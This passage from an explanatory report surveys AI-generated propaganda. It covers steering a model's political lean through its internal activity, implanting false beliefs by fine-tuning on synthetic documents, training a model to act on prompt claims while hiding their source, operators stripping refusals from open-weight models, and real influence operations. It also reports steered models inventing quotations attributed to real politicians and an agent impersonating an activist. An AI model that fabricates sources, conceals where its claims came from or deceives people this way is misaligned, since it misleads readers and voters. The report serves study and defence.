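The language of the question made a large difference. With analytical prompts, Lapa was 9.5 points below the average of the four models in English, 12 points below in Ukrainian and 18.5 points below in Russian. The phrasing also mattered. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, the original Gemma gave the factual position 75% when asked casually in Russian but 35% when asked analytically, even though its analytical answer said that the evidence for that position was stronger. This swing casts doubt on political orientation tests that ask each question in only one way.

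Kamińska and Klynina conclude that what a model was trained on and the language of the question matter more than the model's nominal orientation. They have direct evidence about language, but they did not examine the training data. They suggest that Lapa learned mostly from literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's Russian texts may have included anti-Kremlin journalism. All four models agreed on Crimea, and even Lapa gave the factual position at least 60% on the massacre in Bucha. Both subjects are heavily documented, which fits the evidence that propaganda is most successful where reliable text is scarce.

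The study shows that buyers can't judge a model by the country it was made for. A Ukrainian ministry that chose Lapa for its name and then used it to serve Russian-speaking citizens could spread the narratives it wanted to counter. The study doesn't show that deliberate training on propaganda would fail, because none of the three adapted models was a propaganda bot.

### Changing a model's politics as it writes

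People can also slant an open-weight model without retraining it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At each of its 32 layers, the model represents a text as 4,096 numbers. Tam found a weighted sum of the numbers at layer 18 that was higher for a random Republican tweet than for a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. This sum defines a direction in the model's internal activity, and Tam pushed the activity along that direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar technique to raise and lower a model's confidence.

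When trained to lean left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer health system. When it was trained to lean right, it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers, and it attributed the words and an estimate of the tax increase to a real Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for the quotation. Other completions contained similar inventions, usually attributed to people who might plausibly have held the view.

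An operator who deliberately trains a model to write slanted articles doesn't have to supply false evidence for them, because the model may invent some even if the operator didn't intend it to. A reader who checks whether the congressman exists and which party he belongs to would find nothing wrong.

The method worked unevenly. When Tam pushed the model to the right, it still argued against repealing Obamacare, the health law that Republicans had long opposed. Removing the partisan part of the model's activity did not reliably make answers neutral either. In one example, the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patients. Tam illustrates these effects with selected examples and does not report how often they occurred. The result probably isn't limited to English. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that interventions on models' answers shifted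 their politics in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

### Implanting a false fact

A propagandist may want a model to repeat a particular story as well as favour one side. Most research on training models to do this comes from AI safety researchers, who want, for example, to see how a model behaves when it wrongly treats a test as real use. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. It compared three methods: stating the claim in a prompt, editing the parts of the model associated with the claim, and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true.

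The researchers tested how deeply the model held each claim, which they call belief depth. This covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use this claim in a related task, the researchers asked it for a program to control a smart oven. To challenge the model, they had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

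Editing worked poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in related tasks about as readily as fine-tuned ones, but often abandoned them when challenged. The fine-tuned models mostly maintained the claims and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Telling them they had just been trained on something false made little difference. In a separate test on a reasoning model, giving it more time to think also made little difference.

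Fine-tuning implanted plausible claims more firmly than claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as a mistake when asked to find errors in a text. Like much political misinformation, the story of the 40,000 discarded postal ballots does not contradict basic knowledge, so it should be among the claims that fine-tuning implants most firmly.

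It would also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. The researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained a simple detector to use that model's activity to tell true statements from false ones. The detector caught most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

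The behavioural results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the original model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version in which nothing happened seemed more likely.

### When a prompt is enough

Anyone can give a model a slant by writing instructions or examples into its prompt. McGuffie and Newhouse showed this with GPT-3 in 2020. Its answers about the QAnon conspiracy theory were neutral and mostly accurate until they added three questions to the prompt, with answers written from a believer's point of view. It then answered the same questions as a believer would. This took seconds and no technical skill, whereas giving GPT-2 a slant had taken a collection of manifestos and most of a day.

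Fine-tuning is more likely to be worth the extra trouble if the bias is meant to extend beyond the subject of the training examples. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt and compared it with the fine-tuned versions. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects it produced less, and the right-leaning examples had little effect on most of those subjects. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning was largest for extreme answers that a model's safety training would normally suppress. Simply telling the model to be an economist who values efficient markets changed its tone more than its positions.

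Prompted models also tend to reveal where a claim came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false claims in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On simple questions, the model acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt in its answer or written reasoning only 9% of the time. It often went along with the claim but said it had been given the information, which would expose a propaganda bot to anyone who read the answer carefully.

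This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that prompted models readily used false claims. The results differ mainly because Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as its source. Slocum and colleagues also picked the most effective of 20 prompts for each claim, so 9% is probably not the best a prompt can achieve.

A prompt is probably enough for short posts on a single subject, since nobody questions the model and an operator can discard a bad answer. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for a public chatbot, because users may ask about anything, argue with it and notice when it contradicts itself.

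Fine-tuning has drawbacks besides the computing it requires. A propagandist who wants a new story each day can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but implanting each new claim through fine-tuning requires new documents and more training. The training can also damage the model. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on false food-safety advice lost 16.2 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and Sutradhar and Roger found that implanting a single false fact made a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

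The two methods can also be combined. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to treat whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt as true. After training on about ten thousand claims, the model was tested on new ones. On simple questions, it acted on them without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time. In some answers it invented authorities to support the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. When challenged repeatedly, it still gave up claims more readily than models trained on a single claim. They did this so that safety tests would take fewer resources, but their result suggests that a propagandist might not always have to choose between a model that holds a claim firmly and one whose claims can be changed quickly.

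A provider's control over a model depends more on who runs it than on whether it is prompted or fine-tuned. The provider of a closed model can train it to refuse some requests, look for suspicious ones, and cut off customers. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong in 2020 and worried more about copies without any. Fine-tuning through a provider's own service keeps the model under the provider's control but weakens one safeguard. All of Graham and colleagues' training sets passed OpenAI's screening, so to catch such a slant, a provider would have to test the finished model on unrelated subjects.

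None of this applies to an open-weight model on someone's own computer, where the operator can remove any refusals.

### Small models and missing readers

Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, well below the best available in 2026. Within the range they tested, Slocum and colleagues found that implanting a false claim worked better as models grew. Models larger than that might still resist a false claim because they know more that contradicts it. The strongest evidence of a spreading slant comes from GPT-4.1, which was much larger than Gemma 3 12B by most estimates but is now old.

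Other models judged most of the answers, which makes it possible to score thousands of them, but judges from different companies can agree because they share a political lean. Slocum and colleagues left out answers that their judge rated ambiguous, which could make a model seem more committed to a claim than it was. Sutradhar and Roger warn that when they also rewarded a model for not mentioning its prompt, they were training it on the same behaviour they used to measure belief. A high score might then show only that the model had learned not to mention its prompt.

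The only people outside the research teams who read the output were the 16 who rated Reddit replies and the users of 4chan. The 4chan users noticed GPT-4chan because it posted so often, which doesn't show whether they could have recognised it from a single post. The political scales don't measure what readers would notice either. A shift of 0.186 might be obvious to someone who compares two answers side by side, but a chatbot's users normally see only one.

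## Who runs propaganda with language models, and how many people see it?

The known operators include Russian and Chinese contractors, state broadcasters, advertising agencies and one person in Bangladesh who named a program "fake_news_3.py". Most give instructions to an ordinary commercial model instead of training their own. They can produce far more text than before, but few have a large audience for it. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has a large audience and could spread propaganda to it just by changing the chatbot's answers.

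### DCWeekly before and after AI

In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly.org, which looked like a Washington news site, was part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists did not exist, and it took most of its articles from other outlets. Its operators planted invented stories among these articles, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated its invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

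The site is useful to researchers because its operators switched to AI on a known date. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. Some articles went online with the model's notes still attached, including one note that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. Other notes contained importance scores for source articles, so the operators probably also used the model to choose what to publish.

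After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and comparing with those two would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, but one of their measures does not quite support this. A statistical model described each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and they calculated the entropy of each mixture:

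*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which is an increase of about half, although the paper calls it almost a doubling. More importantly, entropy here measures how many topics an article mixes. A site that devoted each article to a single topic would score zero, however many topics it covered.

The change in sources is better evidence. Copying works only with articles that already have the right slant, whereas a model can translate Russian articles and add a slant to mainstream ones. The subjects also changed. Between June and October 2023, a separate classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and its score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

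To find out whether the extra output lowered quality, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1). The older articles were copies of work by experienced partisan writers, so the model did roughly as well as they had. With only ten articles from each period, though, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

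The survey measured how people responded to articles that researchers showed them, and nobody has published how many Americans read those articles on the site. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the planted stories look like real news. If so, their number is a poor measure of the site's influence.

### CopyCop and its own models

The operation continued after it was exposed, and within months similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities. The security company Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop, and its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025. At least 141 of them posed as French news outlets, and others belonged to a fictional fact-checking organisation that published in languages including Turkish and Swahili.

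DCWeekly had depended on OpenAI, which could have blocked its access. Recorded Future concludes that CopyCop very likely runs open-weight models on its own servers, where no provider can see what it writes. Recorded Future believes that CopyCop's sites are operated by John Mark Dougan, the American who spoke in Moscow about changing "worldwide AI". At the same meeting he complained that no good model existed for amplifying Russian news. He later showed French television a script that used software for running models locally. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have linked him to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which reportedly helped pay for the servers.

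Recorded Future names two likely models, both versions of Meta's small Llama 3 8B that other people had modified to remove refusals. This identification is closer to a guess, because it rests on the two versions' popularity and on a stray message stating the model's training cutoff, which models often get wrong. Dougan also said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model, but it is unclear whether he did the fine-tuning. CopyCop is therefore good evidence that propagandists use models without refusals, but much weaker evidence that they train models on propaganda.

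Removing refusals may have made the model less reliable. Some CopyCop sites published messages from the model that the text was unclear and more context was needed. An editor would have caught these, so it seems nobody read the articles before they went online.

Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant because its stories about particular politicians regularly get high engagement. Those stories often come with deepfakes or fake interviews, and pro-Russian influencers spread them. The network's mass-produced articles spread much less. In 2024 it published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. But as of early June that year, Recorded Future had seen little or no amplification of CopyCop's new AI-generated content on social media. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans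 that the company found in April 2025, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or appeared on social media.

### What GoLaxy says it can do

Almost everything outsiders know about GoLaxy, a Beijing company, comes from 399 pages of its own documents, which two Vanderbilt University researchers found and released as an archive (Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*). The documents include profiles of 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other people. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and that no one has publicly confirmed direct government control.

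The company advertises itself as an analyst of public sentiment, but in the documents it claims that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can target individual users with messages and reshape opinion for the Chinese government, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A discussion on Lawfare describes a system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas, with operations aimed at Hong Kong in 2020 and at Taiwan's 2024 election.

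The Record takes the documents as a sign that Beijing has moved from clumsy slogans to messages tailored to individual weaknesses. But a company that wants state contracts has good reason to exaggerate, and no published figure shows how many people GoLaxy reached. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has also analysed the documents. That analysis can correct any mistakes in the first reading, but it can't confirm that the system works as GoLaxy says.

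GoLaxy is typical of how China organises such work. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a system in which for-profit firms supply the party and the state with tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

### What the AI companies have caught

AI companies can see an operator's prompts, so they know more about how propaganda is made than about who reads it. But operators occasionally ask a chatbot to edit reports on their own results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. In another of its reports, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had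 more than 300 shares or comments. This is fairly good evidence of failure, since a unit reporting to its superiors would be more likely to exaggerate its success than to understate it.

OpenAI also found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had generated seven posts with a single prompt, six of which appeared on X from different accounts. One post got over 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. Since the same prompt produced both posts, the difference in views is most likely due to the size of the accounts' existing audiences.

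Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, most of which got little or no engagement from real people. In one, the French advertising agency LKM Company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. It sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests the agency worked for whoever paid.

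The operations that clearly reached people used broadcasters. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had created in 2017. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude for captions and voiceovers, at least some of which went on air. These outlets had an audience before they used AI, so the size of that audience doesn't show how much Claude added. Claude may only have let them do the same work with fewer people.

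In OpenAI's latest case, described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia promoted a fake think tank called the "International Burke Institute", which published an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote only the posts that advertised the articles.

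The table sets the main operations side by side.

| Operator | Purpose | Use of the model | Output | Measured audience | Who identified the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly | Turn Americans against Ukraine | Rewrote, translated and scored articles | 2.4 times as many articles a day | Unknown for the site; tens of thousands repeated one planted story | BBC and Clemson University |
| CopyCop | Weaken support for Ukraine | Rewrites news articles | Over 300 new sites in 2025 | High engagement for some planted stories, little for bulk text | Several research groups and governments |
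| GoLaxy | Serve Chinese state interests | Profiles people and tailors messages, by its own account | Unknown | None published | Its own documents |
| Chinese police unit | Silence critics | ChatGPT edited reports; local models reportedly did other work | Over 50,000 posts | Under 150 posts with more than 300 shares or comments | OpenAI |
| Rybar | Praise Russia and criticise Ukraine | Wrote posts and comments | Batches of posts for X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | OpenAI |
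| International Burke Institute | Lend Russian views academic authority | Wrote promotional posts | Posts on five platforms | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | OpenAI |
| LKM Company | Serve paying clients | Wrote and rewrote articles | At least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers | Anthropic |
| BBS Bilisim, a Turkish firm | Sell election manipulation in Malaysia | Built voter targeting and ran fake accounts | About 1,000 X accounts | No sign of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
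| Radio Lengo Songo | Promote Russia in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily broadcasts | Listeners not counted | Anthropic and All Eyes on Wagner |

In five of these nine cases, a single AI company made the attribution. Outsiders can examine the websites and accounts that the company lists, but not the prompts and account records that tie them to an operator. The same is true of a network of about 300 accounts that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The attribution in the radio case is stronger because the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip and had independently identified the people involved.

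Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. The scale mainly measures whether content has moved from one kind of outlet to another, so it is a poor guide to how many people the content reached. OpenAI rated Rybar's operation 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Another Russian operation got a 4 because African news sites published articles credited to "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not seem to exist. One of that operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

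In February, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported no breakthrough capabilities among influence operators. In May, the group described attackers in general as moving to "industrial-scale application" of generative models. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. The last two findings describe how much operators use AI but don't give audience sizes.

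### When the developer sets the slant

A chatbot's developer can change what millions of people read by editing a few lines of its system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on Musk's social network, X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and began publishing its prompts. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code for making Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

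Those episodes were so crude that users noticed within hours, but a smaller shift could last much longer. The New York Times tested Grok on political questions under successive versions of its prompt. It reported in September 2025 that the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, and to the left on some social questions. Users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said it had corrected this.

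In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. The Guardian found in January 2026 that ChatGPT cited it in some answers. A slant that one developer introduces can therefore reach people who have never used that developer's chatbot.

Other companies openly sell a political point of view. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, offers a chatbot called Arya. In 2024, users extracted its instructions, which were to treat climate change as a scam and accounts of the Holocaust as exaggerated. Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, took a milder approach in August 2025 with a search chatbot that relied heavily on conservative outlets. Reporters who used it still got the answer that Trump had lost the 2020 election, so a company evidently can't guarantee a chatbot's conclusions by choosing its sources. People who pick a partisan chatbot probably share its politics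 already, so such products seem more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them.

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required all generative AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second requirement stops developers from passing the test by making a model refuse every political question. These rules cover services in China, but a model trained to meet them may behave the same way when someone downloads it elsewhere.

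NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on pro-China false claims (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24%. Refusals explain most of the gap. The Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the Western ones (Mediaweek, *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users*, 2026).

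Across all questions, including those they refused to answer, the Chinese chatbots gave an answer that failed to debunk the claim 29% of the time and the Western ones 23.5%. The gap is wider among the questions they did answer, at 38% against 24%, because the Chinese chatbots answered fewer of them. The test used only ten claims, so these percentages are rough. In one case, DeepSeek falsely said, when asked, that China had blockaded four Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025.

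The headline figure of 53% combines false answers with refusals, which leave the user uninformed but not misinformed, so it overstates how often Chinese chatbots spread propaganda. It is a fairer measure of how often they fail someone who wants to check a rumour.

### Sites that exist for the advertising

Many people who publish false news with AI have no political aim. In May 2023 NewsGuard counted 49 websites that consisted mostly of AI-written news, and two years later it counted 1,271. The typical site has a generic name and publishes many articles a day with little or no editing. Its owner earns money when visitors see advertisements, which automated exchanges place without the advertiser choosing the site. In June 2023 NewsGuard found advertisements from 141 well-known brands on such sites, and Google had placed more than 90% of them.

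When an article costs almost nothing to produce, a few hundred visitors may make it profitable, even if they don't believe it or finish reading it. A thousand sites could have fewer readers in total than one local newspaper, so the number of sites is a poor estimate of the audience. But a site needs some real visitors to make money, which gives its owner a stronger reason to find readers than a contractor who only has to report a number of posts.

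The same people sometimes produce both political propaganda and commercial marketing. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned had Claude write batches of 50 posts that praised a government minister, and used the same template to advertise shops. LKM designed its articles partly to improve its sites' search rankings, a common marketing technique.

### The sceptics' case

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People could already find more misinformation than they could ever read, but most read very little of it. A small minority reads most of it, usually because it fits views they already hold. More misinformation would therefore have little effect unless demand for it also rose.

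They were also not very worried about better or more personalised falsehoods. A real photograph with a false caption already works well, and reliable publishers can use AI to improve their own work. Personalising a message requires good data about the reader and a way to reach them, and a language model provides neither.

The operations since then mostly fit the argument about supply. DCWeekly more than doubled its output without becoming more persuasive, the Chinese police unit found almost no audience for 50,000 posts, and Rybar's posts did well only where an account already had followers. Doppelganger, a Russian network that had experimented with AI, also struggled to find an audience. Meta called it the most persistent covert Russian operation since 2017, but its analysts saw real users do little to amplify the network's fake outlets, CyberScoop reported.

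AI deception was less common in the 2024 elections than many had predicted. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral pieces of AI content during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. But these studies dealt mostly with images, audio and video, which people can sometimes recognise as artificial. A fact-checker who reads a false post usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, so Meta's figure probably misses most AI-written text.

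There is little evidence from 2026 so far. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns from China, one of which blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. OpenAI put both at the bottom of the Breakout Scale. In Latvia, chatbots' citations of hostile state sources did not increase as the vote approached. Anthropic's cases end in August, before the American midterms, so they don't cover the last weeks of that campaign.

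Much political use of AI is open. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different study from the similarly titled one on DCWeekly, researchers interviewed people who make or counter propaganda in India and Taiwan. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because this reduced their legal and reputational risks, and because they wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them. A count of only hidden operations would miss this material, which can reach people through a party's or an influencer's normal channels.

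### What the view counts miss

Critics of the sceptical view reply that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody has found. An AI company can catch only operations that use its own models, and they can avoid this by running other models on their own servers, as CopyCop now does. The Chinese police unit reportedly used local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies also get less help from the US government than they once did. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency have all cut the offices that shared information about foreign campaigns with them.

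Hidden operations could well have larger audiences than the ones companies catch, but the known cases may also overstate typical audiences. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so its less interesting ones may have reached even fewer people. Operators also inflate their own numbers, as when a user of the Malaysian platform asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Someone should also eventually notice a post that reaches a large audience, even if nobody can prove who wrote it.

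Reach is also the wrong measure for some operations. The Chinese police unit wanted to silence particular dissidents. The ChatGPT user said the unit's methods included fake obituaries, false complaints to social networks and posters near relatives' homes. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but it found fake accounts in the name of one dissident, Hui Bo, whose real account had been restricted by X. Such a campaign succeeds if it makes one person stop speaking, and that person's followers then lose a source of information without seeing any propaganda.

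Effects could also build up slowly. The think tank's copied articles and DCWeekly's daily news made both look established, so their operators could later use them to spread a false story. Text that few people read can still end up in a chatbot's search results, as the Pravda network's did. Small influences could add up over several years, but they would be very hard to separate from everything else that changes opinion. The lack of a measured effect is therefore only weak evidence against a slow one.

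The newest concern is groups of accounts that AI agents run with little human direction. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that such groups could keep consistent personas, join real communities and adjust their messages to the responses. The groups' main aim would be to make a fringe opinion look common. A thousand accounts with fifty readers each could do this without any post becoming popular, so a list of viral posts would not reveal the campaign.

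Anthropic found that people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK, shared an AI agent that kept its instructions in long-term memory files. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The group also used an automated system to run networks of Instagram accounts, though Anthropic could not establish how much real engagement they attracted. A conversation with someone who trusts the activist may have more influence than thousands of views from strangers, but it would add almost nothing to the figures companies publish.

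## Does machine-written propaganda change minds?

People may encounter machine-written propaganda when they read an article, argue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, or use a slanted assistant for something else. Experiments have found effects in all three situations, but their sizes differ greatly. The largest effects come from long political conversations, which few people have with a chatbot unless they are paid to.

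### Reading an article

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of machine-written articles, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3. The researchers took six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

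In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics, then rated how much they agreed with a one-sentence summary of each article's message, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. They also rated the messages on the other four topics without reading an article. Among people who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with the message, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

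A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Agreement rose to 45.6% when the researchers removed the two articles, out of 18, that didn't make the intended point. It was 46.4% when they instead gave GPT-3 a prompt in better English. With the better prompt and only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the most persuasive articles using the same survey results, and some articles will have done well by chance.

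In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein noted that many people know little about foreign policy, so propaganda might move opinions less on a better-known subject such as the presidential candidates. The survey also asked for opinions right after people read the article, so it doesn't show whether they still agreed a week later.

Later research has found little sign that machine-written articles have become much more persuasive than human ones. Wack and colleagues found that DCWeekly articles rewritten by a newer OpenAI model persuaded readers about as well as the ones the site had copied. The main advantage of AI-written articles still seems to be that they cost less to write.

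### Conversations that aim to persuade

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of whether this matters. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A ten-point effect can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

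Some people read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were much larger, so they could detect a difference that a smaller study might miss.

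Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to focus on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
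| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

A second model picked the best draft, having been trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about six points to nine, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for a propagandist to run without a provider's knowledge. More reassuringly, tailoring added less than any other change in the table. Many people fear messages that exploit individual weaknesses, and GoLaxy advertises this service.

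Language models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), they competed in text conversations with elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a later experiment, models beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the models' average once the researchers allowed for chance.

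### Voters and candidates

People usually hold firmer opinions about candidates than about policies. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

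*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that conversations with a chatbot in the United States raised support for the candidate it favoured by about two to three points out of 100. The effect was strongest among people who had opposed that candidate, and about a third of it remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, the effect was around three times as large. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than ten points.

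One explanation, from 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, is that American voters had already heard most of the arguments about Harris and Trump, while the Canadian campaign began only shortly before the election. This fits the evidence that the chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying information. In the Polish experiment, the chatbot's effect fell by 78% when researchers stopped it from citing facts, according to Science in Poland.

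Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbot that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than its opponent, even though the researchers had instructed both to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that an imbalance in what the models had learned caused this. Other research has found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content online, and a model may reproduce it. A propaganda bot can therefore make false claims even if the person who set it up didn't supply or want them.

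### Why a flood of facts persuades

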